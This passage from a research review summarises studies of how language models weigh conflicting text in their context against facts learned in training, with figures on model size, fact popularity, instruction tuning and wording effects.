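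### Which findings survive a change of setting

The best-supported finding is that models readily accept coherent text. Xie and colleagues first reported it for models from 2023. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence contradiction with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, and all 31 models they tested followed the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Results from the real documents used by Kortukov and colleagues and from the added explanations in *Task Matters* are mostly consistent with this. Because models accept both true and false passages this way, coherent text can help correct their errors but can also mislead them.

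The finding that well-known facts are harder to override also carries over, but not to every model. Fouilhé and colleagues saw it clearly in 17 of the 31 models they tested, but it was nearly absent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and absent in Qwen3 14B and 32B. They suggest that models trained on enormous amounts of text may store even rare facts firmly. Alternatively, the study's estimate of how often each country appears in the training data may be poor for Qwen3, whose data isn't public.

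Model size is a less dependable guide to how much a model relies on memory. Larger models relied on memory more when the conflicting text was a bare sentence from Fouilhé and colleagues, but less when it was a written passage from Su and colleagues. With real documents, size hardly mattered. Llama 2 7B kept 1.6% of its wrong answers on average, and the 70B version kept 2.0%.

The claim that models generally resist documents that contradict what they learned does not hold, because it came from tests with clumsy name swaps and from models trained on similar questions. The opposite claim, that models accept anything they are told, also depends on the test. GPT-5.5 accepted 98% of false sentences under one instruction and 6% under another.

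No single percentage describes how much a model relies on its memory, because this varies with the question's wording, the text before it and the model's training. Fouilhé and colleagues found that inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia 2.8B's use of the statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered Qwen3 4B's by 28 points. Instruction training reduced reliance on memory by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 models and increased it by 21 in the Ministral 3 models. These effects may differ in ordinary use, because Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models plain text without the formatting that chat models expect and allowed only ten tokens for a reply.

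Evidence on resistance to false documents still comes almost entirely from generated text. Kortukov and colleagues used real documents, but all of them were correct. The contradicting passages in *Task Matters* are partly real, but the study treats both sides as acceptable. None of these six studies tests models on articles written to deceive people, in which the writer chooses the claim and the evidence to suit that purpose.
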